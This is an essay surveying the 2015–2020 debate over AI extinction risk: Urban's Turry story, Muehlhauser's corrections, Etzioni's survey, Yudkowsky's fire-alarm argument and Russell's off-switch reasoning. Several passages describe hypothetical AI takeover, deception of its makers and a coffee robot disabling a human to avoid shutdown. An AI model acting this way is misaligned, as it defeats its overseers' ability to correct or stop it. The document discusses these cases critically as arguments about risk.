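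Urban opened the first part, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), by saying that it had taken him three weeks because he "could not believe" what he was reading. He then drew a stick figure on a graph of human progress, just before the line shoots upwards. The figure can see only the past, to its left, so everything feels normal. To show that the line had bent upwards before, Urban imagined bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock of seeing phones and cars might literally kill him. To shock someone else as much, that man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, because someone from 1500 would not be surprised enough. The person from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban called the interval needed to produce a fatal shock a "Die Progress Unit". It had shrunk from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred,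 so readers could no longer assume that the next few decades would be like the last few.

He then separated narrow AI, which does one task, from human-level AI and superintelligence, and described the intelligence explosion as a climb from village idiot to Einstein and beyond. The blogger Kottke (2015) quoted this passage in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*.

In the second part of his Wait But Why series, Urban drew intelligence as a staircase with animals on its steps. He wrote that a chimp can learn what a skyscraper is but will never understand that humans built it. A machine only two steps above us would be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimps, and one near the top would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. The drawing shows readers why they might be unable to outwit such a machine, or even follow what it was doing. Urban acknowledged in a footnote that he didn't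 use numerical data to place the animals.

He wrote that every species is walking along a balance beam, and that 99.9% of them have already fallen off into extinction. Superintelligence would probably knock humanity off too, he argued, but we might land on the other side, which is immortality. He spent thousands of words on Kurzweil's hopes, including the end of ageing, before he got to the danger, so by then readers stood to lose that future as well as the lives they already expected to lead.

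Only then did he list the doubts he had started with. We make robots, so why would we make a dangerous one? Couldn't we cut the power? Why would a robot want anything? He had been "highly skeptical", he wrote, until he kept hearing very smart people talk about it. Readers with the same doubts were therefore hearing from someone who had shared them, and not from an expert telling them they were wrong. He answered with a story about a 15-person company called Robotica and its handwriting machine, Turry:

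1. The company gives Turry one goal, to write and test as many copies of a friendly note to customers as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it.
2. Turry improves faster than anyone expected, and asks for samples of casual English so that it can learn slang.
3. The easiest way to supply them is the internet. Company rules forbid connecting a machine that learns by itself, but competitors are close behind, so the engineers connect it for an hour.
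4. A month later everyone in the office starts coughing and dies. By the end of the day, humans are extinct.
5. Turry covers the Earth with neat stacks of the note, then sends out probes to write more of them on other planets.

Urban then asked the questions a reader would have and went through the events again. The machine's goal had stayed the same throughout, so it had never turned against anyone. It removed people because they were in its way, with no more hatred than a person feels for hair at the barber's. The story makes the same point as the paperclip maximiser, but the disaster is easier to imagine because ordinary engineers break a rule for an ordinary commercial reason.

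The jokes make the length bearable, and they probably reassured readers that Urban was not a fanatic. He placed the experts on a map, with optimists on Confident Corner and worriers on Anxious Avenue. He compared humanity to the man in *Raiders of the Lost Ark* who grabs the golden idol, says "Adios Señor" and dies. Near the end he argued for the greatest possible caution, then remembered that superintelligence might cure death and worried that caution would delay the cure until just after he died.

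Urban relied on famous names too. He quoted Hawking, Gates and Musk just before arguing that AI could be dangerous, and he countered his own impression that Kurzweil sounded like a crackpot by listing Kurzweil's inventions. Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg were fans of the blog, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine.

### What Urban simplified

Luke Muehlhauser, then the outgoing director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the essay passage by passage in May 2015. He agreed with it in general and ended with an appeal for mathematicians to come and work for him, so he had no wish to discredit it. His corrections still affect most of the steps:

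- Whether progress in general is speeding up is a matter of heavy debate. It may be true of information technology and false of energy or transport.
- Urban wrote that scientists had recently emulated the brain of a flatworm. They had not.
- The median date of 2040 for human-level AI came from pooling several surveys, including some of people who were mostly not AI scientists. The most-cited living AI scientists gave 2050.
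- A very fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence was a minority view. Urban's own figures showed this, since the median expert gave only a 10% chance of its happening within two years.
- Most AI systems of the time did not pursue goals. Apple's assistant Siri, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, followed a long list of rules.

The last correction matters most for the story, because Turry is dangerous only if it pursues a goal. Muehlhauser thought goals would become more important as systems became more autonomous, since nobody can write a rule for every situation. His example was a military drone that finds its own way to a destination set by its operator.

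Muehlhauser thought Urban had been too gentle on other points. Urban had portrayed the people on Anxious Avenue as nervous and unsure of the outcome, but Muehlhauser wrote that many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He also doubted that a company could build a powerful system first and make it safe later. He compared this to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable, when nobody had designed Windows with that in mind.

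Other weak points are visible in the essay itself. Urban got his date of 2060 for superintelligence by adding 20 years to the survey's 2040 median, his own guess at what the experts would have said if asked. He warned readers not to think of machines as people, but called Turry "she" and had it play dumb to fool its makers. He also wrote that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do, and that anyone who claims to know has misunderstood the idea, yet he concluded that almost any AI would turn out badly for us unless someone carefully designed it not to. A sceptic could fairly ask how he could predict a bad outcome without knowing what the machine would do. Urban's answer was that nearly every goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, but that is itself a claim about what it would do.

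Turry's weapon was a swarm of self-replicating nanobots that released poison gas. Elsewhere in the essay, Urban quoted an email from Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined "gray goo" for nanobots that multiply out of control and eat all life on Earth. Drexler wrote that this scare story "belongs with the zombies". Turry's nanobots follow a plan, so Drexler's remark doesn't refute the Turry story, but it might make a reader wonder how realistic the method is.

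### "Real" AI researchers

Once famous people had spoken, sceptics could no longer say that only internet crackpots believed in the danger. According to Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, they now said that a few academics and businesspeople might believe it, but never the real experts. In January 2015 *Popular Science* published "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". The news site Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese company Baidu, and imagined him covering his face with his hand whenever Musk or Hawking spoke. The most quoted line came from Ng, who said that worrying about dangerous superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

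Ng's comparison leaves open that the problem could arise one day, but suggests that planning for it now would waste time, as nobody has yet set foot on the planet. Hawking and his co-authors had used the alien message to argue the opposite, that a distant arrival is a reason to prepare. Which comparison fits better depends on how long preparation would take and how much warning we would get, and we can't learn either from the comparisons.

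The appeal to real researchers was a fair reply to an argument from authority. Hawking and Musk did not work on AI, and anyone who had accepted the danger on their word had reason to reconsider when people who knew more about AI disagreed. The sceptics also argued that AI was nowhere near human level and that nobody could see a path to it, and Bengio had made his point about a wall of complexity in the *Popular Science* article. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Disappointed expectations had led to harsh cuts in research budgets, so researchers had a professional reason to play down dramatic talk, whatever they privately thought of the risk.

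Journalists often answered a claim that Bostrom had not made. Brundage complained of opinion pieces that tried to debunk Gates and Musk by listing what AI could not yet do. Bostrom agreed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but he argued that making them safe could be hard enough to justify starting now. The economics blog *Marginal Revolution* carried a post by the writer Ramez Naam quoting an expert who said that "smart computers won't create their own goals". This did not address Bostrom's fear, which was that a machine would keep the goal people had given it.

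Headlines also made individual researchers sound more dismissive than they were. Two articles presented Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft, as saying there was nothing to fear. In a longer radio interview, he compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, but he also said the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small.

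### Alexander's list

Alexander answered in May 2015 with a list of his own. Each person on it had to work in AI or machine learning and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a large company. They also had to have made several strong statements supporting the idea of a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both.

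Russell came first, with a textbook used at 1,200 universities, though some machine learning researchers dismissed even him as belonging to an older kind of AI. He had compared people who expected no risk for centuries with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who declared that nobody would ever extract atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Richard Sutton, who had co-written the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), warned that if we made superintelligent slaves, we would have superintelligent adversaries. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said when asked in an online discussion that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable.

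Alexander also quoted Russell as saying that senior people who had never publicly shown concern were privately coming to think the field should take the issue very seriously. If so, AI researchers looked less worried than they were, which is how pluralistic ignorance begins. But the evidence is Russell's report of private conversations, which outsiders could not check.

Alexander worried that his list would give the false impression of a field split between believers and sceptics. He thought both camps agreed that human-level AI was a long way off, that banning AI research would be foolish, and that a few bright people should start work on the problem without any panic. Even LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that people should think about a very unlikely AI uprising and design precautions. The camps still disagreed about urgency, and about whether a sudden takeoff could leave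 no time to prepare. Krakovna (2015) repeated Alexander's conclusion in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* on the Future of Life Institute's website, writing that there was less controversy than one might expect.

He was right that the two camps were asking for similar things in 2015, but their estimates of the danger were much further apart. In the same week, Muehlhauser wrote that many of the worried people thought extinction more likely than not, while LeCun called the risk very unlikely. People with such different estimates could agree on a small research programme only because it was cheap.

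Alexander's hand-picked list also could not show how common the worry was. Together with the sceptics' list, it showed that some respected researchers took the subject seriously and some did not. His criteria also let in people who expected a singularity without fearing it, such as Moravec, who welcomed it. Two of the twelve, Turing and Good, were dead. Alexander also cited a survey, which could in principle show proportions, but he admitted that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to answer it.

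His readers raised selection bias in the comments. One said that an unreasonable number of astrophysicists believe there is or was microbial life on Mars, perhaps because people who hope for it are more likely to go into the field. Alexander replied that nobody should dismiss AI researchers as biased while dismissing everyone else as ignorant, since that would leave no one to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could well be untrustworthy, for different reasons.

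## Ridicule and silence among AI researchers, 2013 to 2022

A student who had published nothing had less protection than the professors on Alexander's list, who could call AI dangerous and keep their jobs. David Krueger, who began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013 and is now a machine learning professor there, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field extinction from AI was "a taboo topic". He said researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it" and that this delayed public discussion by years. His opening statement named nobody whose career had suffered. He has described his own experience in more detail elsewhere, and it was more mixed than his testimony suggests.

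### A student in Montreal

Krueger believes he was the second person to go into AI largely because he worried about human extinction. In late 2012 he watched online lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and began to think that machines as capable as people might be a couple of decades away, rather than the century he had assumed. He expected that the experts in Montreal would either have good reasons not to worry, look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not have really thought about it. A few did welcome replacement, but most hadn't thought about it.

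Krueger kept quiet at first because he wasn't sure how people would react. Over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and that what came after was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a machine would probably want to spread through the universe and would have better uses for the matter in the Earth and its inhabitants, but he doesn't think he changed anyone's mind. His labmates also seemed surprised that he had an opinion on the question. He had given them his conclusion before his reasoning, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would have received the argument.

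Dismissals of AI risk became more common after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, said that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio played the danger down on Radio-Canada, then posted the interview to his research group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger replied at once that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He thought the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to attract wider support. He also thought that competition would push companies and countries to use powerful AI whatever the long-term risk, so political change mattered more than research. On fear-mongering, he considered some distortion in the press a minor harm worth accepting if it got the public to see AI as more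 than science fiction.

The discussion had 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger describes it as coming out of the closet as a doomer, although nobody used that word yet. He says that in those years virtually everyone he spoke to about the subject "openly mocked" him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

The mailing list discussion doesn't suggest much of a taboo, however. A famous professor replied eleven times to Krueger, then a master's student, in front of the whole group. Krueger's first message said that the study of these risks was quickly becoming a reputable field. He may have faced a good deal of scorn, but he went on to a doctorate and a professorship, with no obvious damage to his career.

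### Politeness, and the wrong kind of expert

By 2016 Krueger was facing less ridicule. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that year, gave the subject some legitimacy, and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on it. Bengio now accepted that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably work on it, but he thought other problems were more pressing. Krueger places him slightly closer to those who were worried than Ng, who had made the remark about Mars.

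When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would tell him that was cool and name their own speciality, such as computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried too, they would say not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs, though they may only have been showing him the courtesy researchers give anyone with an unusual project. The mockery had at least started arguments, but these conversations ended before anyone had considered his reasons. Some people were also growing irritated with the subject because they thought talk of extinction distracted from more immediate problems. Krueger traces the lasting rift between "AI safety" and "AI ethics" to this period.

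Stuart Russell was already a senior researcher when he raised the problem on a panel at a major AI conference as early as 2013. Neural network researchers Krueger knew wrote him off as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had pushed aside. Russell's textbook predated the dominance of neural networks, so they could regard him as an expert in the wrong methods. That was a fair reason to doubt his forecasts of what neural networks would soon do, but it was a poor answer to his main point, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal is dangerous whichever method produced it.

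Krueger suspects that neural network researchers didn't want to hear that their success might be bad news, because their methods had finally started to work after years as the underdogs. This is a guess about their motives, and the same researchers also knew better than anyone how often their systems failed, which could have made them sceptical even if they had no wish to protect their field.

### Etzioni's survey

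In September 2016 *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni objected to the press coverage of Bostrom's book and to Bostrom's use of surveys, and answered with a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AI association AAAI had sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

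In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would be achieved. Eighty of them, or 41%, replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the people who should know considered AI a threat.

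The magazine also published a reply by Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worriers in the field as unworried. By the same reasoning, Bostrom would count as unworried, since he thought experts' dates were, if anything, too early. They added that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away, and that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

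Bostrom had asked about the threat when he surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but it doesn't show that half of them feared a catastrophe, because "on balance bad" falls well short of extinction. The note under the article gave only Dafoe's post at Yale, though he was also a research associate of FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

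Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The fellow could insult Bostrom in a respected magazine without being named, although Bostrom had published his own long argument under his name. In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni wrote that he should not have used the quotation and had not meant to endorse it. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. He did not withdraw the survey, which he said offered "unique data". Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni had himself acknowledged the challenges raised by AI risk.

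### Insults and funding

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists dozens of insults that sceptics had used in print, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic", "paranoid" and "mental masturbation". Sceptics had also called people who work on AI safety "megalomaniacal" and "AI weenies". Those two insults, and many of the other colourful ones, come from a single work by a web developer. The list shows that public ridicule was easy to find, but it doesn't measure how colleagues treated one another.

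Another passage in the same paper comes closer to the pressure Krueger described. Yampolskiy says that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote an earlier paper on malevolent AI, meaning AI deliberately designed to do harm, because they were concerned about how it might affect the development and funding of AI research. He gives no names and reports no threat. But senior people in the field were discouraging a publication because of its effect on the field, and as far as he reports, they did not claim it was wrong. Their fear is understandable, since AI had lost its funding before when the public mood changed.

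Yampolskiy thinks AI researchers have an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers, grants and stock options depend on the technology going ahead. He compares the industry with tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. But the same argument applies to him, because his reputation as an AI safety specialist depends on the danger being real. He calls sceptics smart and ethical, yet defines their position as doubt about the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". Many people joined that community because they were already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence. A newcomer who doubted the danger might well have felt uncomfortable saying so there.

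### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) offered a general explanation of why people fail to act on the danger. He uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. He based the argument on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968.

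The experimenters asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, white smoke came through a vent and thickened until it filled the room, while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. Some students were alone, some sat with two other real participants, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. The rates below come from *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier LessWrong post.

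| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 38% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of the groups. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, and the students in the others stayed even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky had read several replications and thought the effect would hold up, though he added that psychology's recent failures meant putting a "maybe-not marker" on everything.

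He attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance, with everyone trying to look calm so as not to seem panicky. He argues that a fire alarm fixes this, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. He could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. People still leave because everyone knows that everyone else can hear the alarm, so they can go without looking foolish. If they had stayed in the smoke only because they doubted there was a fire, they should doubt the alarm even more.

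Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were ignoring signs of danger, and that no unmistakable warning would ever come. Experts often see a technology coming only when they are about to build it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Anyone less well informed than Wright or Fermi would have had even less warning.

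He also argued that leading researchers had described in popular articles the signs that would convince them AGI was near, without noticing that those signs would come too late. They would be convinced when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine impressed them in conversation as a person would. By then, he thought, AGI would more or less exist. Any earlier result, however striking, would leave room for argument. After a program beat the best humans at Go, one person could say that AI had made great progress and another that Go was easier than people had thought.

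At a conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. Yudkowsky asked from the audience what was the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered, much more tentatively. One said that a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that scores on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that test common sense, would not rise from 50% to 60% to as high as 80% to 90%. A few months later a new result reached about 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but made it look less safe. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's earlier confidence had come from a wish to damp down hype and win some applause. The silence could also mean that the question was hard and the panel was thinking about it, which he partly concedes.

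His other evidence came from a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. One group gave an even chance that machines would do every job better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead of every job, said 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers were giving socially desirable answers to a question they couldn't answer. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that the group who said 121 years had first given dates for several specific jobs, and may have kept moving the date back to stay consistent. If so, the gap reflects the order of the questions more than social pressure.

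At the end, Yudkowsky suggests a test for readers who think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years but feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do about them. If the feeling of uncertainty goes away, he argues, it came from the lack of agreement among people rather than from doubt about when AGI will arrive.

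### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) tentatively accepted that people hide fear out of embarrassment, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm rang as well, and a woman sitting with actors stayed in her chair. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left promptly when a person in a vest gave them. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that when alarms do work, it is usually because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, or come from an authority that will make trouble for anyone who stays.

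More importantly, she doubted that people need an alarm. In her experience, one person asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and someone gets up to look. Each remark makes the next easier, and embarrassment only slows the process. She thought concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering had spread from a few worried people in roughly this way, without any single moment when it became respectable. A worried researcher can therefore make it a little easier for the next person to speak, and can point to evidence that doesn't depend on personal courage, such as an opinion survey. She wrote that Hawking's warning was more like a fire alarm than the Go victory was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgment.

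One LessWrong commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* replied that alarms can be rare and that their rarity can still be a serious problem. People have to build them, the commenter argued, and nobody had built one for AI. Grace made a similar point and suggested agreeing in advance on measurable warning signs and how to respond to them. Etzioni also proposed warning signs, which he called "canaries". According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and Winograd schemas, which was also the answer Yudkowsky's panel had given.

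Grace also questioned whether the experiments are about embarrassment at all. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard someone apparently having an epileptic seizure. Some thought they alone had heard it, and others thought that one or four more people had heard it too. They and these other people couldn't see each other, so they had little reason to worry about looking foolish. Those who thought others had heard the seizure still took, on average, more than three times as long to help as those who thought they were alone. The researchers attributed this to each person feeling less responsible when others could act.

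The students in the smoke didn't report hiding any fear, either. Those who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been protecting their pride, but if they were telling the truth, they had no fear to hide, because the calm around them had changed what they believed.

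### Fear, disbelief or lack of interest

Most researchers may have said nothing about extinction simply because they thought the claim was weak, or the danger too remote to be worth their time. Yampolskiy records that an AAAI panel in 2009 reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and the possible loss of control over machines, and was sceptical of both. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said she thought AGI was further off than he did, and that she worked on AI applications because it was a job she could do.

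If many researchers had been hiding a belief that superintelligence was near, Etzioni's anonymous survey should have revealed it. Only six of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. Some of the 113 who didn't reply may have thought differently, but the result supports the view that doubts about timing were sincere.

The survey answers about danger suggest the opposite. In the survey of machine learning researchers that Grace helped to run, the median respondent gave about a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an outcome as bad as human extinction. In Bostrom's survey, more than half gave at least a 15% chance of some kind of bad outcome. Researchers who gave such answers in private didn't think the worry was absurd, even though people who raised it in public were being told it was. That fits stigma better than disbelief, but it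 could also be inattention, since a respondent can tick 5% on a form without thinking about the risk before or afterward.

Krueger's own account suggests that inattention was common. He found that his colleagues mostly hadn't thought about the question, so they had no view to hide. One reason, as in the seizure study, may be that each of them could assume someone else was dealing with it. Stigma may also have contributed indirectly, because a student who hears a professor dismiss a subject as science fiction is less likely to read about it, and so may never form an opinion that would be risky to express.

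Most of the testimony about fear comes from people who are proud of having spoken. Krueger says that his decade of arguing ended with leading experts signing a 2023 statement he had initiated, and Bengio is now a prominent advocate of the view he once dismissed. A story with that ending is more satisfying if the beginning was hard, so people tend to remember the beginning as harder than it was. The testimony is also biased in the other direction, because people who were frightened off, or who left the field after a bad reception, have had less reason to write about it and a smaller audience. The comparison with Trump and many of the insults in Yampolskiy's list appeared in print, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on memory.

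The evidence for the stronger claim, that researchers feared for their careers, is Krueger's word, his own caution as a new student, and Yampolskiy's brief report about funding. Established people, such as those on Alexander's list, ran less risk. None of the surveys asked researchers whether they had ever kept a worry to themselves, so nobody can say how many of those who stayed quiet were afraid.

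## Popular books and journalism, 2017 to 2022

Urban had asked readers to accept a scenario with poison-gas nanobots, and Bostrom's book was dense and academic. From 2017, several writers tried to make catastrophic AI risk sound ordinary, using a robot butler, a news explainer, a list of odds and a film about a weapon. The fullest attempt was Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Some neural network researchers had dismissed Russell, a Berkeley professor, as an expert in the wrong methods.

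### Gold, gorillas and a robot butler

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls trying out his argument on a lay audience in November 2013, years before he wrote the book. He spoke at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London to mostly retired people without a scientific background. He named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including universal death, eternal life and a visit from aliens, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. For a later talk he imagined an email exchange in which aliens write to humanity and get an out-of-office reply. He also describes watching *Transcendence* in a Boston cinema and shrinking in his seat as anti-AI activists in the film gunned down a Berkeley AI professor.

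Russell blames the danger on how his field defines success. Engineers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and people supply those objectives. If people leave something out, a more capable machine makes the result worse. Russell compares them to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In an essay for OpenMind, he wrote that getting what one asks for "is not always a good thing". Yudkowsky makes the same point with a wish-granting device, but most readers already know about Midas and don't have to imagine any new technology.

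The gorilla comparison explains how one species can lose control to another without any hatred between them. Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what we allow them. Scott Emmons, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, praised the passage as an example of sounding like a human being. The comparison is weaker as evidence because, as Russell himself points out, people design AI, whereas gorillas had no say in how we turned out. Humans also evolved by competing to survive. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that would make it want to dominate anyone.

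Russell mostly illustrates superintelligence itself with Robbie, a robot butler who shops and books appointments for a woman called Harriet. In *Book Review: Human Compatible* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), Scott Alexander wrote that the book somehow made the risk "not sound weird", and that he could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along. The book still includes strange material, such as a quotation from Moravec about superminds in cyberspace, but Russell doesn't dwell on it. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* similarly called his approach practical and down-to-earth, and Vernon wrote in the *Church Times*, in *AI and forgetting being human*, that Russell avoided unnecessary hype.

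Alexander thought Russell made AI risk credible partly by starting from harms already familiar from newspapers, such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. Readers realize they already believe AI is dangerous and only have to extend that belief to future systems. Russell's main example is social media. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable, and people with extreme views are more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. But Alexander cited a study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism from social media use, and complained that Russell buried such doubts under alarming language. If the current harms turn out to be exaggerated, readers who were persuaded by them have less reason to believe in the future danger.

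### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's best-known household example applies the argument about the off switch to a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In October 2019 he defended the argument in an online debate with Yann LeCun, who had just co-written the *Terminator* article. Russell wrote that if a human might switch off the robot, and the robot could press a button to switch off the human, it would press the button even with no hatred or built-in survival instinct. He called this "a simple mathematical observation", according to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

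Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing else counts. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off on the way, its expected score is 0.99. Pressing the button that prevents this raises the expected score to 1, so the robot presses it.

The Next Web (2019) listed five replies from LeCun. The first was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, so its owner can turn it off. By then, however, it has already disabled someone. He also said that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. This is a better reply, because Russell's result depends on the coffee being the only thing that counts. A robot that loses 0.5 points for disabling a human won't do it to gain 0.01. Designers would still need a penalty for each of the other harms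 it might do, including those they hadn't thought of, which was Midas's problem. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought both sides were confused and warned that the exchange might disorient newcomers.

Critics had complained that Barrat and Bostrom offered few remedies. Russell proposed one, which was to build machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but which are uncertain what those preferences are. In his 2020 slides, he concluded that such a machine would ask permission and let people switch it off. Alexander illustrated this with a robot that starts turning his dog into paperclips. When he shouts and lunges for the switch, the robot takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood him, and stays still.

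Alexander also explained a gap in the plan. A robot might conclude that someone values paperclips at 80 cents when she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence would correct the robot if it never considered that possibility, but if it considered every possibility, it would never learn anything general. Russell admitted that nobody had a working example of a machine that could solve this.

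### Russell answers his critics

In one chapter of the book, Russell answers objections one at a time. He adapted the chapter for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He starts with remarks he considers hardly worth refuting, such as the remark that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He attributes these to well-known AI researchers but doesn't name them, so readers can't check what they meant.

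Stuart Russell's reply to the claim that superintelligence is too far off to worry about is one of his strongest. He argues that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because we can't say in advance how long the preparation would take. The asteroid makes the same point as the alien message, though nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive the way astronomers can for an asteroid. He also rewrites Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars so that people are already working on moving the human race there, without having thought about what anyone will breathe.

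Russell deals equally well with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, and it hasn't protected them from us. He answers those who accused worriers of ignoring AI's benefits by saying that nuclear engineers who worry about meltdowns aren't against electricity. Accidents such as Chernobyl also deprived the world of many of the benefits of nuclear power.

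His answer to "we can always just switch it off" is less convincing. He writes that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of that, and that we can no more switch it off than we can beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. This assumes the machine already outclasses us at everything relevant. A weaker one might try to resist and fail, which would warn people. Alexander's answer to the related idea of keeping AI in a box is more practical. He suggested that if thousands of AI systems run everything from cars to social media, boxing them all is no more plausible than boxing electricity.

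Russell objects when others guess at motives, but he does it too. He rightly calls Oren Etzioni's accusation of Luddism against Musk and Hawking an *ad hominem* argument. But when a report by a group of AI researchers describes superhuman robots as probably impossible, he attributes this mainly to "tribalism". He also defends Musk's competence by pointing out that Musk has invested in AI projects, although investors needn't understand the research they pay for.

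The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised the hardest objection, that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that a machine can understand a problem without caring about it, and that becoming more capable doesn't change its goals. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver, for example, won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

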